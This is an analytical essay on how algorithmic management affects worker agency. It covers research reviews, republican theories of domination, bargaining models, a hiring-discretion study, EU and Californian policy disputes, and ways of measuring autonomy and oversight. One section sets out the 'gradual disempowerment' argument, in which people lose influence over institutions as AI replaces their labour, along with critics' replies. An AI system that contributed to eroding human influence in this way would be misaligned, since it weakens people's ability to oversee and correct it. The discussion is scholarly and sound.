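Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020) apply this tradition to software in *Algorithms at Work*, a review of research from several disciplines. They start from a 1979 book by Richard Edwards, who held that employers direct, evaluate and discipline workers, and that workers resist. Factories controlled workers with assembly lines, and large offices used job descriptions and written rules. Kellogg and colleagues find that employers now use algorithms in six ways to direct, evaluate and discipline workers.

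Employers direct workers by restricting what they can see or do and by recommending the choices the employer prefers. Food-delivery platforms, for example, showed drivers only some of the available shifts and orders, and the drivers could not tell what was missing. At a telecommunications company, a system advised salespeople on how to approach customers, but its advice often conflicted with their judgement about whom to target. The salespeople could not see the reasons for the advice, although their commission depended on the sales. They only pretended to follow it, and the company eventually fired many of them.

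Employers evaluate workers by recording and rating them. In one large warehouse business, handheld scanners recorded when workers were late or searched the wrong bin. Software turned these records into a score and alerted a manager if it stayed low. Rating combines opinions and results into a measure of performance. One company gave each contractor a single score based on ratings from managers, colleagues and clients and on whether the contractor kept to budgets and deadlines. Contractors with higher scores got better access to new projects.

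The last two mechanisms, replacing and rewarding, are forms of discipline. Ride-hailing platforms could immediately deactivate drivers whose passenger ratings or acceptance rates were too low, and did so, because other drivers were available to replace them. Rewarding gives workers money, opportunities or recognition for doing what the employer wants, often in real time. One employer turned sales into a basketball game, in which a deal with a promising customer counted as a "layup" and a cold call as a "jump shot". Screens around the office showed the game's progress.

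Kellogg and colleagues also argue that secrecy helps employers. A company that describes its system as fully automated may be playing down its own part in setting the rules, which makes it harder for workers to know whom to challenge. The bankers Lee and colleagues interviewed were in a similar position when they had to explain refusals without knowing the reasons for them.

The review shows what employers can do with algorithms, but not how many do it, and many of its examples come from online platforms. It also describes employers who organised similar work very differently. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, workers competed for each task and had to be constantly on call. CloudFactory ran its tasks more like an assembly line, which reduced competition and let people choose their hours more freely. This supports the claim that the important decisions are about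 the system as a whole, but it also shows that employers can choose to offer better conditions without workers bargaining for them.

### Freedom and unchecked power

Political philosophers add a reason to object even when the employer chooses well. In the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party), a person is unfree if someone else has unchecked power over her, whether or not they use it. The usual example is a slave with a kind master. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson made a related argument in *Private Government* (2017), which compares employers to governments that do not answer to the people they rule.

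In *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, Muldoon and Raekstad (2022) apply the idea to couriers and drivers who get their work through apps. They define a company as dominating a courier when it can interfere with her choices and she has no control over how it does so. Interference includes penalizing an option as well as removing it. For example, if the company lowers a courier's score for declining an order, she can still decline, but doing so is now worse for her. According to the Platform Cooperativism Consortium's *Platform Cooperativism and the Political Philosophy of Workplace Technologies*, platform workers who reject too many offers get lower reputation scores, and then fewer chances to earn.

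Domination becomes algorithmic when an algorithm directly determines how some or all of this power operates, so that instructions reach the worker without anyone interpreting them or making a decision. In the companies they discuss, Muldoon and Raekstad regard the owners and managers as the dominators, not the software. The software lets owners and managers dominate workers in more detail than a human supervisor could.

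This explains why it is a problem that the home-care worker can arrange her own visits only as long as her employer allows it. Higher pay would not solve this, because her employer would keep the same power.

Muldoon and Raekstad draw on early labour republicans to argue that being able to resign does not free a worker from domination. People without property must work for some employer, even if they can choose which one, so employers can largely dictate the contract. Once the work begins, employers also decide on the tasks, the assessment and the rewards. Resigning only exchanges one boss for another, and some people cannot afford to do even that. In The Irish Times' *Think what's going on in the gig economy has nothing to do* (2023), the researcher Cini described couriers for whom the job was their only means of survival. A specialist with three other offers is much better placed, because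 her employer has to worry about losing her. Domination is therefore a matter of degree, although the definition makes it sound all or nothing.

The argument is less convincing about workers who like the arrangement. Muldoon and Raekstad accept that many gig workers enjoy logging on when it suits them. Shaf Hussain, a London courier quoted in Resilience's *Gigification* (2025), said that the companies controlled him, but he valued the little independence he had: "I've not got any human boss on me." Hickson (2023) argues in *Freedom, domination and the gig economy* that defending gig work in terms of individual freedom hides serious threats to workers' liberty. That may be true of the companies' advertising, but Hussain knew about the control and still preferred the app to a supervisor. His preference suggests that some workers care more about everyday discretion than about who has the final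 say, though it does not show that the company's power is harmless.

Republicans also have reason to value human review, because an employer's power to dismiss the picker is no longer unchecked if a tribunal can reinstate her. The claim that later review cannot repair the loss is therefore too strong for dismissals. It is more convincing for targets, because a tribunal that reinstates one picker usually leaves the company free to raise the threshold for everybody.

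### If employers need workers less

Workers can bargain because employers need them, and AI may reduce that need. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could gradually lose influence over economies, cultures and states without any AI system seizing power. People influence these institutions through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also because the institutions depend on them. Companies need staff, and states need their citizens' labour, taxes and military service, which gave governments a reason to provide education and extend political rights.

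As AI does more of the work, both kinds of influence could weaken. Unions lose leverage when an employer can use AI instead of their members. An employer who keeps people in charge on principle may lose business to rivals who do not. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to workers. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens.

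A standard model of bargaining shows what this could do to a union. In the solution proposed by John Nash in 1950, two parties choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains, where each party's gain is what it gets beyond what it would have without a deal. Suppose a warehouse and its staff can share 100 units of value a week if they agree, and each side would have 20 during a strike. The staff's share, *w*, is then the number that maximises

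(*w* − 20) × (100 − *w* − 20)

which is 50. Now suppose that robots and software would let the warehouse keep 60 during a strike. The second bracket becomes (100 − *w* − 60), and the staff's share falls to 30. The numbers are invented, but they show that workers can lose bargaining power before anyone loses a job. The same would apply if they were bargaining over how the productivity score works.

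*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses bargaining theory to model relations between people and AI in general. If AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the other party in the model is whoever controls it, which at work is normally the employer. Workers could lose leverage early, since *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. A few managers with good AI assistants might then keep a business running through a strike that would once have closed it.

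Critics doubt that all this would disempower everyone. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, a website about AI safety, accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that some would still own capital, which AI systems could invest for them. So unless AI systems work against people's interests, a small number of owners, executives and officials would be more likely to end up with power than humans would be to lose it altogether. This is a strong objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose power, but it doesn't reassure unions, who fear that a few owners will have power over everyone else.

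The same notes suggest that people could deal with a gradual problem as it emerges, when they will understand it better. Waiting is risky for workers, because by the time the problem is obvious they may have lost much of the leverage they need to respond.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios leave out conflict and collective action. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas real societies notice this and organise against it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues also expect elections to continue, but think they would matter less once governments no longer depended on voters' work.

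The comparison with oil states leaves room for hope, because Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and remains one. Institutions that workers build while employers still need their work may outlast that need, particularly if courts enforce them. Kulveit and colleagues make a theoretical argument and do not measure any loss of union influence so far, but their argument gives unions a reason to seek legal rights now instead of relying on their ability to strike.

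### Giving workers a say over the system

The collective remedy is to bargain over the system before the employer introduces it. In the warehouse, workers' representatives would need to know how the company calculates the score, what the score leaves out and what happens to people who fall below the threshold. Consultation would let them object to any of this, but the company could still go ahead. With codetermination, they could refuse the score until it took account of faulty scanners. They would have trouble using either right if they could not find out how the software works.

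*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) treats such bargaining as a form of self-government. It argues that when unions negotiate the terms on which employers use AI, workers are governing the systems that direct their work, so government agencies should not override those terms with their own guidelines.

Others want workers to own the system. Muldoon and Raekstad blame domination on power relations within companies, not on the technology, so they think a platform owned by its workers could use algorithms without dominating anyone. Christiaens (2024) agrees that giving workers control of a platform's design would create new opportunities for autonomy, but warns that such cooperatives must overcome serious challenges before they can be a realistic alternative to the ordinary gig economy.

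### Outsiders and minorities

A union answers to its members, but AI systems at work also affect other people. The warehouse union might accept the score if the company applies it only to agency staff. Permanent workers would have used their collective power successfully, but agency staff would be worse off. Job applicants have no union at the company that screens them, and a bank employees' union has no duty to customers the software refuses. These people may need public rules to protect them, but *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* would not allow such rules to override a bargain.

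Gig workers are especially easy to leave out of collective organising because platforms usually treat them as independent contractors, and some platforms prevent them from contacting one another. Cini told The Irish Times that this sector can be organised only if traditional unions try unfamiliar ways of campaigning. Until they do, collective agency will mostly be limited to people in more secure jobs.

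Collective consent also does not give individuals control over their own tasks. If staff vote by 60 to 40 for software that fixes everyone's route in return for higher pay, the 40 who lost have no more discretion than if a manager had imposed it. Unlike the home-care worker, they had a vote and can campaign to change the agreement. For a republican, this equal share in control may be enough to make them free. A work psychologist would still expect the fixed routes to reduce their motivation, and nothing in Karasek's findings on strain suggests that a vote cancels the effect of low discretion.

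A collective agreement therefore needs to leave some decisions to individuals, including some about the tools they use. If a union keeps AI assistants out of an office to protect jobs, an employee who would gladly give them her paperwork and spend the time with clients cannot do so. The agreement also needs to include some protections that a majority cannot bargain away, such as a hearing before dismissal.

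## The view that AI can give workers more agency

Employers' organisations, some economists and workers who like using AI want employees who are tired of paperwork to be free to hand it to an AI assistant. They think people gain agency when they can do more of the work they care about, even if software carries out many of the steps.

### Less drudgery and wider skills

Most jobs include tasks that the worker would gladly give up. Suppose a social worker spends 15 hours a week writing up her visits to families. If an AI assistant drafts the notes, she has more time for the families. She also keeps control over the task, because she tells the assistant what to write, checks and corrects its drafts, and can go back to writing the notes herself.

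Economists who favour augmentation, which means using AI to extend what people can do instead of replacing them, also argue that AI could give decision authority to people lower in the hierarchy. Many decisions now require a specialist because few other people have the knowledge. With a good diagnostic tool, a nurse might treat patients she now has to refer to a doctor. The employer and the law would have to let her decide. If she may only read out the tool's answer, she has no more authority than the loan officers. She also needs to know enough to notice when the tool is wrong.

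The case is especially strong for some disabled workers. BusinessEurope (2026), a confederation of European employers' organisations, cites research suggesting that AI can make it easier and cheaper to adapt jobs to their needs. For example, a blind employee can use software that describes charts and scanned documents instead of waiting for a colleague to read them to her.

BusinessEurope also cites a survey in which 62 per cent of Europeans viewed robots and AI at work positively and 70 per cent thought these technologies improved productivity. These opinions are about the technology in general, and someone can hold them while disliking the program that allocates her shifts.

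### Software in place of a supervisor

Supporters also argue that software can treat people more fairly than a supervisor does. A supervisor may give the best shifts to friends or punish someone for an old quarrel. A program that follows a fixed rule gives two workers with the same record the same result, and an employer can test the rule on past cases before using it.

However, a rule applied consistently can still be wrong. The warehouse's productivity score, for example, underrates every picker who has a faulty scanner. Workers also need to see the rule to know whether it is fair, and the crew member who asked about shifts at the bar could not see it. The fairness argument therefore also supports telling workers how the software decides.

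### Managers who overruled a hiring test

If software makes better decisions than managers, letting them overrule it may do more harm than good. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015; final version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li tested this with records from 15 companies that hired for low-skilled service jobs. They could not name the job, but compare it to data entry or call-centre work.

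The companies introduced an online test of applicants' skills, personality and fit for the job. An algorithm turned the answers into a score of green (best), yellow or red (worst). Recruiters saw the scores but could hire whomever they preferred. The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed, because the companies paid for weeks of training and half of the workers who had left did so within 99 days.

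The researchers had data on nearly 266,000 hires, about a third of them made after testing began. The companies introduced the test in different places at different times, so the researchers could compare similar hires made with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed in their jobs about 25 per cent longer.

They then counted an exception each time a recruiter hired someone while passing over an applicant with a better score. To compare recruiters who faced different applicants, they divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible:

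exception rate = exceptions made ÷ maximum possible exceptions

Suppose six green and four yellow applicants compete for four jobs. A recruiter who hires three greens and one yellow makes three exceptions, because three greens were passed over for that yellow. Hiring all four yellows would have made 24 exceptions, because six greens would have been passed over for each yellow. The recruiter therefore made 3 of 24 possible exceptions, a rate of 12.5 per cent. The average rate in the study was 22 per cent.

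Recruiters who overruled the test more often hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with about 6 per cent less time in the job, even among recruiters at the same location with similar applicants. More overruling should have led to better hires if recruiters did it only when they had information the test had not captured. Hoffman and colleagues estimate that workers would stay about 15 per cent longer at a company whose recruiters all had low exception rates (the 10th percentile) than at one whose recruiters all had high rates (the 90th).

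This was not an experiment, and other explanations are possible. The data did not include job offers, so a recruiter who hired a yellow because every green had declined would seem to have overruled the test. The result held when the researchers considered only cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this problem was less likely. They also followed applicants whom recruiters first passed over and hired in a later month. Greens in this group stayed about 14 per cent longer than reds hired ahead of them. The gap between passed-over greens and yellows was only 4 per cent and could be due to chance.

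Workers hired by recruiters with high exception rates were no more productive per hour, so there was no evidence that recruiters had accepted shorter stays in return for faster workers. However, the estimates were imprecise, and hourly output was available for about a quarter of hires.

The study is good evidence that these recruiters overruled the test too often for their employers' purposes. It is weaker evidence about skilled work or teamwork, where Hoffman and colleagues think a manager's private knowledge may be more valuable. They also warn that limiting discretion could demoralise managers and would be a mistake when managers have useful information. The test was much simpler than current AI systems, but Sele and Chugunova's later results on accuracy are consistent with the study's findings.

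### Whose interests a manager's discretion serves

Hoffman and colleagues explain their results with a simple model in which a recruiter's satisfaction with a hire is

(1 − *k*) × *a* + *k* × *b*

Here *a* is the applicant's value to the company, and *b* is anything else that draws the recruiter to the applicant, such as a shared hobby or a mistaken impression from the interview. The number *k*, from 0 to 1, measures how much *b* counts. If *k* is 0, the recruiter wants exactly what the company wants.

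This gives critics of human review a strong argument. If overrides mostly reflect managers' preferences and errors, a law that protects the power to override protects those preferences and errors. Applicants gain no agency when their chances depend on a recruiter's hobbies instead of a test score.

But the model leaves out the applicant's interests, since *a* is the value of the hire to the company. Every exception in the study gave a job to a lower-scoring applicant instead of a higher-scoring one. Stricter use of the test would have changed which applicants got jobs, without giving any of them a chance to be heard. The results also don't directly cover dismissals, where a manager can use discretion in the worker's favour, for example by cancelling the picker's dismissal because her scanner was broken.

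The study therefore weakens the claim that human review makes decisions more accurate, at least in simple hiring. It does not affect the arguments from dignity and contestability, which concern how employers treat people as well as whom they choose. An employer could meet both concerns by letting recruiters make exceptions, requiring them to give reasons, and showing them how their hires turn out. Hoffman and colleagues suggest giving recruiters more of this feedback.

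### The employers' case against new rules

In Europe, employers have made their case mainly in response to a planned EU law, the Quality Jobs Act. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026), published in July, lists algorithmic management as one of five areas on which the Commission asked employers and unions for their views.

BusinessEurope had answered the first round in January. It listed ten EU laws that already apply to AI at work, from data protection to working time, and argued that more laws would slow investment and widen Europe's productivity gap. It asked instead for a single guide to the existing requirements, support for training and low compliance costs for small firms. It also prefers to let companies and unions find their own solutions, and opposes a mandatory threshold for the share of workers covered by collective agreements.

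The German employers' confederation BDA takes a similar position. Its *Position paper on AI and algorithmic management at work* (2026) calls for a "once-only principle", with cross-references between laws to prevent overlapping duties. Its *Position paper on the European Commission’s proposed Quality Jobs Act* (2026) adds that good jobs come from competitive companies, not new regulations.

Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, reply that none of the main EU laws covers every algorithmic management tool in conventional employment. They add that a system can comply with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets. For example, the warehouse might collect the picker's data lawfully and record it accurately, but demand a speed few people can sustain.

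A Commission survey of small and medium-sized companies partly supports the employers' view. According to caleaeuropeana.ro's *Eurobarometru*, a Romanian news report on the results, 42 per cent of these companies already used AI or algorithmic management, mostly in a limited and experimental way. Three quarters expected it to improve the quality of jobs, and 49 per cent named legal uncertainty as an obstacle. Legal uncertainty is a good reason for the simpler guidance BusinessEurope wants, but a new law that settled open questions could also reduce it. The expectation of better jobs comes from the employers themselves, and 49 per cent of them did not trust these systems with decisions about staff.

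In the same survey, 90 per cent of companies said people made the decisions and only 2 per cent used fully automated systems. If these figures are accurate, a ban on fully automated dismissals would change little for most of them. The employers' objection is more convincing against duties that apply to every tool, which were the main issue in a dispute in California.

### California's 2025 veto

In 2025 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 7, the "No Robo Bosses" bill, but it did not become law. It would have required employers to notify workers before using an automated system for employment decisions. Employers could not have relied solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss someone, or to deactivate a contractor's account. Workers could also have requested the data behind these decisions.

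In September CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, and dozens of other business groups asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. They objected that it covered any tool that "assists" with a decision, even simple scheduling software, and said workers would get so many notices that the notices would stop being useful. They also argued that a small shop might not know who built its software or what affects the results, that its supplier might refuse to say, and that answering requests for data could take staff dozens of hours. The groups wanted notices only for serious decisions, such as dismissals, that are made with little or no human involvement.

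They also gave the example of a customer who reports that a contractor behaved inappropriately. In their reading, the bill would have forced the company to investigate fully before ending the contract, even if the complaint was about safety. This is a fair objection to a rule without an emergency exception, but a company could protect customers by suspending the contractor while it investigates.

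Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October. In his message, printed in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), he accepted that unregulated use of these systems can harm workers. But he thought the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He also opposed its ban on using customer ratings as the main input, because ratings can help employers reward good work. He preferred to see first how well forthcoming state privacy regulations worked. CalChamber welcomed the veto and said business leaders were ready to work on a more targeted approach.

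Newsom's message is strongest on notices. Workers would learn little from a warning about every rota program, and could miss the one notice that matters. The message is weaker on dismissals. Newsom wrote that the coming regulations partly covered them by helping workers understand how employers use their data, but a worker who understands why software dismissed her may still have nobody who can reverse the decision. A narrower bill could have dropped the notices for harmless tools and kept the rule on dismissals. Legislators returned to the subject in 2026.

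### Who decides what happens to the time saved

The hopeful view depends on workers being able to use the time AI saves them. Suppose the social worker has ten families and spends 25 hours a week with them and 15 hours on notes. An AI assistant cuts the notes to five hours. If her caseload stays the same, she can give each family an extra hour. But each family now takes only three hours of her week, so her employer could instead give her 13 families and fill 39 of her 40 hours. She would have less paperwork, but three more families and no extra time for each. Karasek's research suggests that the extra demands could add to her strain unless she also gained more say over her work.

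Defenders can reply that this is still an improvement. Three more families get help, she spends more of her week on work she values, and higher output can pay for higher wages. An employer who fills every free hour may also lose staff to one who does not. These are good points, especially for workers with scarce skills, who can ask for a share of the gains. They are weaker for someone who cannot afford to resign, and the families might prefer the extra hour.

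It also matters who chooses the tasks to delegate. The social worker may want AI to write her notes while she keeps judging which children are at risk. Her employer may prefer software that scores the risk and leaves her to enter the data. Both count as using AI to support her, but the second takes away the part of the job she trained for. A colleague might choose differently because writing notes helps him think.

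Aloisi and De Stefano cite an experiment by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in three German firms, where consulting workers improved job quality and preserved productivity gains. Three firms are too small a sample to be conclusive, but the result suggests that employers can accept some of the collective view and give workers a say in these choices without losing the benefits they expect from AI. Whether employers are delegating the right tasks is partly an empirical question, which researchers have begun to study by asking workers what they would like to hand over.

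## How a loss of agency can be measured

Researchers study agency at work by asking workers which tasks they would hand over to AI, surveying them about how much discretion they have, testing how well reviewers catch a system's mistakes, and running laboratory experiments on how much control people feel. Each method can miss what another would find. For example, a survey about working hours would miss a loan officer's lack of authority over refusals.

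### Questionnaires about discretion

The Work Design Questionnaire (WDQ), which Frederick Morgeson and Stephen Humphrey published in 2006, is a successor to Hackman and Oldham's job survey. According to the University of Frankfurt's *International WDQ website*, it was meant to give people more options for designing jobs than older instruments did. It has 77 items on 21 features of a job, and it divides autonomy into scheduling (such as the order in which people do their tasks), decision-making and methods (how they do them). People rate how far they agree with statements such as "The job allows me to make a lot of decisions on my own."

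This division is useful for studying how software affects autonomy. If software schedules the home-care worker's visits, her WDQ score for scheduling autonomy would probably fall sharply, while her score for autonomy over methods might not change.

The WDQ's autonomy items do not mention software, so researchers can use them before and after an employer introduces a system, or in workplaces that have never had one. For the same reason, a low score does not show whether software or something else, such as a strict supervisor, caused it.

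Other questionnaires measure the extent to which software manages a worker. Parent-Rocheleau and colleagues (2023), in *Creation of the algorithmic management questionnaire*, developed 20 items on monitoring, goal setting, scheduling, performance rating and pay, and tested them on 1,332 gig workers in three samples. Workers who reported more algorithmic management also reported less autonomy and less complex jobs. Their answers reflected both differences between individuals and whether algorithms actually performed these functions. *Measuring Workers’ Perceptions of Algorithmic Control* describes the development of items for a similar scale.

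Röttgen and colleagues (2025) developed a shorter questionnaire, with 11 items, from a German theory of how people carry out work. In this theory, a person fully controls an activity if she sets the goal, plans and schedules the work, does it, and gets useful feedback. The questionnaire measures how many of these steps software has taken over. In one item, people rate from 1 to 5 whether information technologies "make specifications, which tasks or assignments I have to complete".

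Researchers validate a questionnaire by checking that it measures what they intended. Röttgen and colleagues first interviewed seven workers managed at least partly by algorithms, and reworded unclear items. Ten psychologists then sorted 27 candidate items into categories, and the researchers mostly kept the items the psychologists agreed on. The researchers also compared groups that ought to differ, and found that freelancers on an online platform averaged 2.57 out of 5, while employees from a mix of occupations averaged 1.79. Among 100 warehouse workers, scores correlated at 0.71 with scores on the questionnaire by Parent-Rocheleau and colleagues, so about half of the variation in one matched variation in the other.

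The link with autonomy was much weaker. Röttgen and colleagues gave 297 platform, warehouse and delivery workers three WDQ items on decision-making. The correlation between autonomy and algorithmic management was −0.14, which corresponds to about 2 per cent of the variation in autonomy. For scheduling by software, it was only −0.05. The choice of items may explain some of this, because the researchers left out the WDQ's items on scheduling. But the result also suggests that exposure to algorithmic management should not be treated as lost autonomy. Someone who gets every task from an app may still decide a great deal about how to do it, and jobs without such software can also leave workers little to decide.

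Workers can also report only what they notice. Röttgen and colleagues argue that their items describe facts about the job, so people's moods should not distort the answers much. This is plausible for an app that assigns tasks, but less so for monitoring, which an employer can hide.

### The Human Agency Scale

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked workers about individual tasks, because questionnaires about whole jobs do not show which parts of the work people want to keep. They took the tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and included only those that people do on a computer at least once a month. Between January and May 2025, 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations rated 844 of these tasks. Each worker first talked about their job in a short recorded interview and then rated only tasks they had done themselves. The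 study also had 52 AI experts, mostly academic researchers and engineers, rate what AI agents could do at the time.

The workers first considered how much they enjoyed a task and how worried they would be about their job if AI could do it. They then rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted AI to do the task for them completely. The average rating was above 3 for 46.1 per cent of tasks. The most common reason for wanting this, given in 69 per cent of favourable responses, was to free up time for higher-value work.

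Strong preferences were rare. About 7 per cent of tasks averaged 4 or more, and about 6 per cent averaged 2 or less. Tax preparers gave the highest possible rating to having AI schedule appointments, while ticket agents were among the least willing to let it trace lost baggage. In arts, design and media, only 17 per cent of tasks averaged above 3. One participant wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious but added, "No content creation." These results support both the hopeful view that many workers would gladly give up some of their work and the warning that it matters which part they give up.

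Shao and colleagues also introduced the Human Agency Scale (HAS), which has five levels of human involvement. The invented examples in the table show how the levels apply to the social worker's notes.

| Level | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The AI agent does the whole task alone | The agent writes and files the note from a recording of the visit |
| H2 | The agent needs minimal human input to perform at its best | The social worker confirms a date and a name |
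| H3 | Agent and human are equal partners and do better together than either would alone | They draft and revise the note in turns |
| H4 | The agent needs human input to complete the task | The agent cannot finish the note without her observations |
| H5 | The agent cannot function without continuous human involvement | She directs every sentence and the agent helps with the wording |

Shao and colleagues associate levels H1 and H2 with automation, and H3 to H5 with AI that supports a person. They do not regard higher levels as better.

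Workers chose H3 most often in 47 of the 104 occupations, and H5 most often in only one, editors. The experts rated 16 occupations as mostly H1, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents. Workers chose a higher level than the experts for 47.5 per cent of tasks, the same level for 26.9 per cent and a lower level for about a quarter.

Shao and colleagues place about 32 per cent of tasks in a "red light" zone, where the experts thought AI was capable but workers had little desire for automation. Employers have a reason to automate these tasks because AI may already be good enough, but doing so would often take away work that people want to keep.

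### Whether the answers show what workers want

Shao and colleagues asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", and interpret their answers on the HAS as the level of human agency they desire. But workers may want more or less agency than they think a task needs. The social worker might want to be rid of her notes but choose H4 because she expects AI to get them wrong. An illustrator who would hate to stop drawing might choose H1 because she believes AI could produce an acceptable drawing alone.

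The follow-up question has the same problem of mixing preferences with facts about the task. Workers who chose H3 or above could select reasons for the collaboration, including that the task involved high-stakes decisions they would like to control and that it required physical actions or specific knowledge.

The gap between workers and experts may therefore arise because workers want more control than the technology requires, or because they have a lower opinion of the technology than the experts do. The interviews give some support to the second explanation, since 28 per cent of workers expressed fears or other negative feelings about AI, and the most common concern in this group was lack of trust in its accuracy or ability. If workers underrate AI, evidence of its reliability might change their minds, but it would not persuade those who want to keep the task anyway. Researchers could separate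 the two explanations by asking workers whether AI could do the task without them, and then whether they would want to stay involved if it could.

The experts' ratings are also uncertain. Their agreement on the HAS was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.511, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. The experts were also judging AI agents as they were in early 2025, and agents have since become much more capable. If experts gave lower ratings today, the gap would widen even if workers' ratings stayed the same.

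Another difficulty is that people in the same occupation disagreed about the same tasks. Shao and colleagues used a statistical model to divide the variation in desire for automation into differences between tasks and everything else, after allowing for workers' backgrounds and attitudes to AI. The share that lay between tasks was

0.066 ÷ (0.066 + 1.254) = 0.05

or 5 per cent. They regard this as a real but modest signal. Averaging several workers' ratings makes the signal clearer, but the survey had few ratings per task. The 1,678 people who originally took part gave 7,016 ratings, so even if all of these had concerned the final 844 tasks, there would have been only about eight for each. With eight ratings, the reliability of a task's average (where 1 means that it contains no noise) would be

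0.066 ÷ (0.066 + 1.254 ÷ 8) ≈ 0.30

This is therefore a weak basis for ranking individual tasks. Shao and colleagues repeated the analysis with 238 tasks for which the signal was stronger, and the share of variation between tasks rose to about 40 per cent. But some increase was to be expected, because they had selected tasks on which workers agreed and whose averages were far from the overall average. The distribution of tasks across their four zones of desire and capability stayed much the same, which suggests that the overall pattern is more reliable than the ranking.

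The disagreement is informative in itself, because it supports leaving some choices about AI tools to individuals, even under a collective agreement.

The sample also affects how far the results apply. Of the original participants, 1,060 came from Prolific, a website for paid studies, and 184 from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Participants tended to be younger than the workforce in the same occupations. People who find work online may also be more comfortable with AI than their colleagues. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have hidden their real views because they feared job loss or surveillance.

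### Involvement without authority

Even perfectly accurate answers on the Human Agency Scale (HAS) would measure only involvement, which is one part of agency. Suppose a social worker must enter data throughout the day so that software can score the risk to each child. Her work would be rated H5, the highest level on the scale, because the system cannot function without her, even though she makes none of the decisions.

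*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to separate involvement from authority. It turns the five levels into settings for AI systems, from A1 (the agent acts alone) to A5 (the human leads throughout), and tests AI models on tasks such as changing airline bookings. It distinguishes three kinds of human participation: clarification, where a person supplies missing information; feedback, where she corrects a draft or plan; and control, where she can approve, veto or override an action before it takes effect. Only control comes close to decision authority, so a workplace survey that used this distinction could identify people who supply a lot of information but have no veto.

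In one example from Wu and colleagues, a traveller wanted the cheapest economy flights. At A1, the agent asked no questions and rebooked the traveller in business class. At A3, it asked about the cabin and booked correctly. At A4, it also booked correctly but took 50 per cent more turns than at A3. Across the benchmark, an equal partnership completed up to 65 per cent of the tasks that had failed when the agent worked alone, but giving the human more authority than that brought smaller gains and sometimes made results worse. Wu and colleagues decided how the human participants would behave in each test, so the results measure how well a system performs and not how much authority workers want.

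Another approach is to ask which tasks give people a feeling of freedom. For *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 American workers about 171 tasks they knew well. Workers associated the tasks most exposed to AI with more freedom, creativity and happiness than other tasks. If this is right, AI may affect the work people value before it affects the drudgery. Shao and colleagues found that workers were less willing to hand over tasks they enjoyed, although the correlation was modest (−0.28).

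Ranjit and colleagues measured exposure with an index based on patents, which indicates what AI might do rather than what employers have installed. They also used language models to extend the ratings to 10,131 tasks. The models' ratings agreed moderately to well with people's answers on the original tasks, but simulated ratings are weak evidence about tasks that no real worker rated. The survey shows where a loss could happen, but finding out whether it does would require studies of workplaces where AI has taken over such tasks.

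### How well reviewers catch mistakes

The easiest measure of agency for a manager or official who reviews AI decisions is the override rate, the share of recommendations they reject or change. Employers can usually calculate it from the software's records. A rate near zero may be a sign of automation bias, but a good reviewer would also override very little if the system were nearly always right. A high rate may come from careful checking or from a dislike of the software.

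To tell these apart, an employer needs to know which recommendations were wrong. The hit rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct ones that she overrides. Psychologists combine the two in a measure called d-prime, which comes from research on how well people detect faint signals:

d-prime = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

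The function *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50 per cent gives 0, and 20 per cent gives −0.84. If a reviewer overrides wrong and correct recommendations equally often, the two terms cancel out and d-prime is 0. D-prime is higher the better she distinguishes wrong recommendations from correct ones.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. Reviewer A overrides 50 recommendations, of which 20 were wrong. She has overridden 20 of the 100 wrong recommendations, a hit rate of 20 per cent, and 30 of the 900 correct ones, a false-alarm rate of 3.3 per cent. Her d-prime is −0.84 − (−1.83), or about 1.0. Reviewer B has no time to read the cases and overrides 50 at random. Five of these are wrong, so both of his rates are 5 per cent and his d-prime is 0. Reviewer C distinguishes wrong from correct recommendations as well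 as A does but overrides much more readily.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations overridden | 50 | 50 | 193 |
| Wrong ones overridden, out of 100 | 20 | 5 | 50 |
| Correct ones overridden, out of 900 | 30 | 45 | 143 |
| Hit rate | 20% | 5% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 3.3% | 5% | 15.9% |
| d-prime | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 110 | 140 | 193 |

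A and B both have an override rate of 5 per cent, but only A exercises oversight. C's override rate is nearly four times A's, although C is no better at recognising mistakes.

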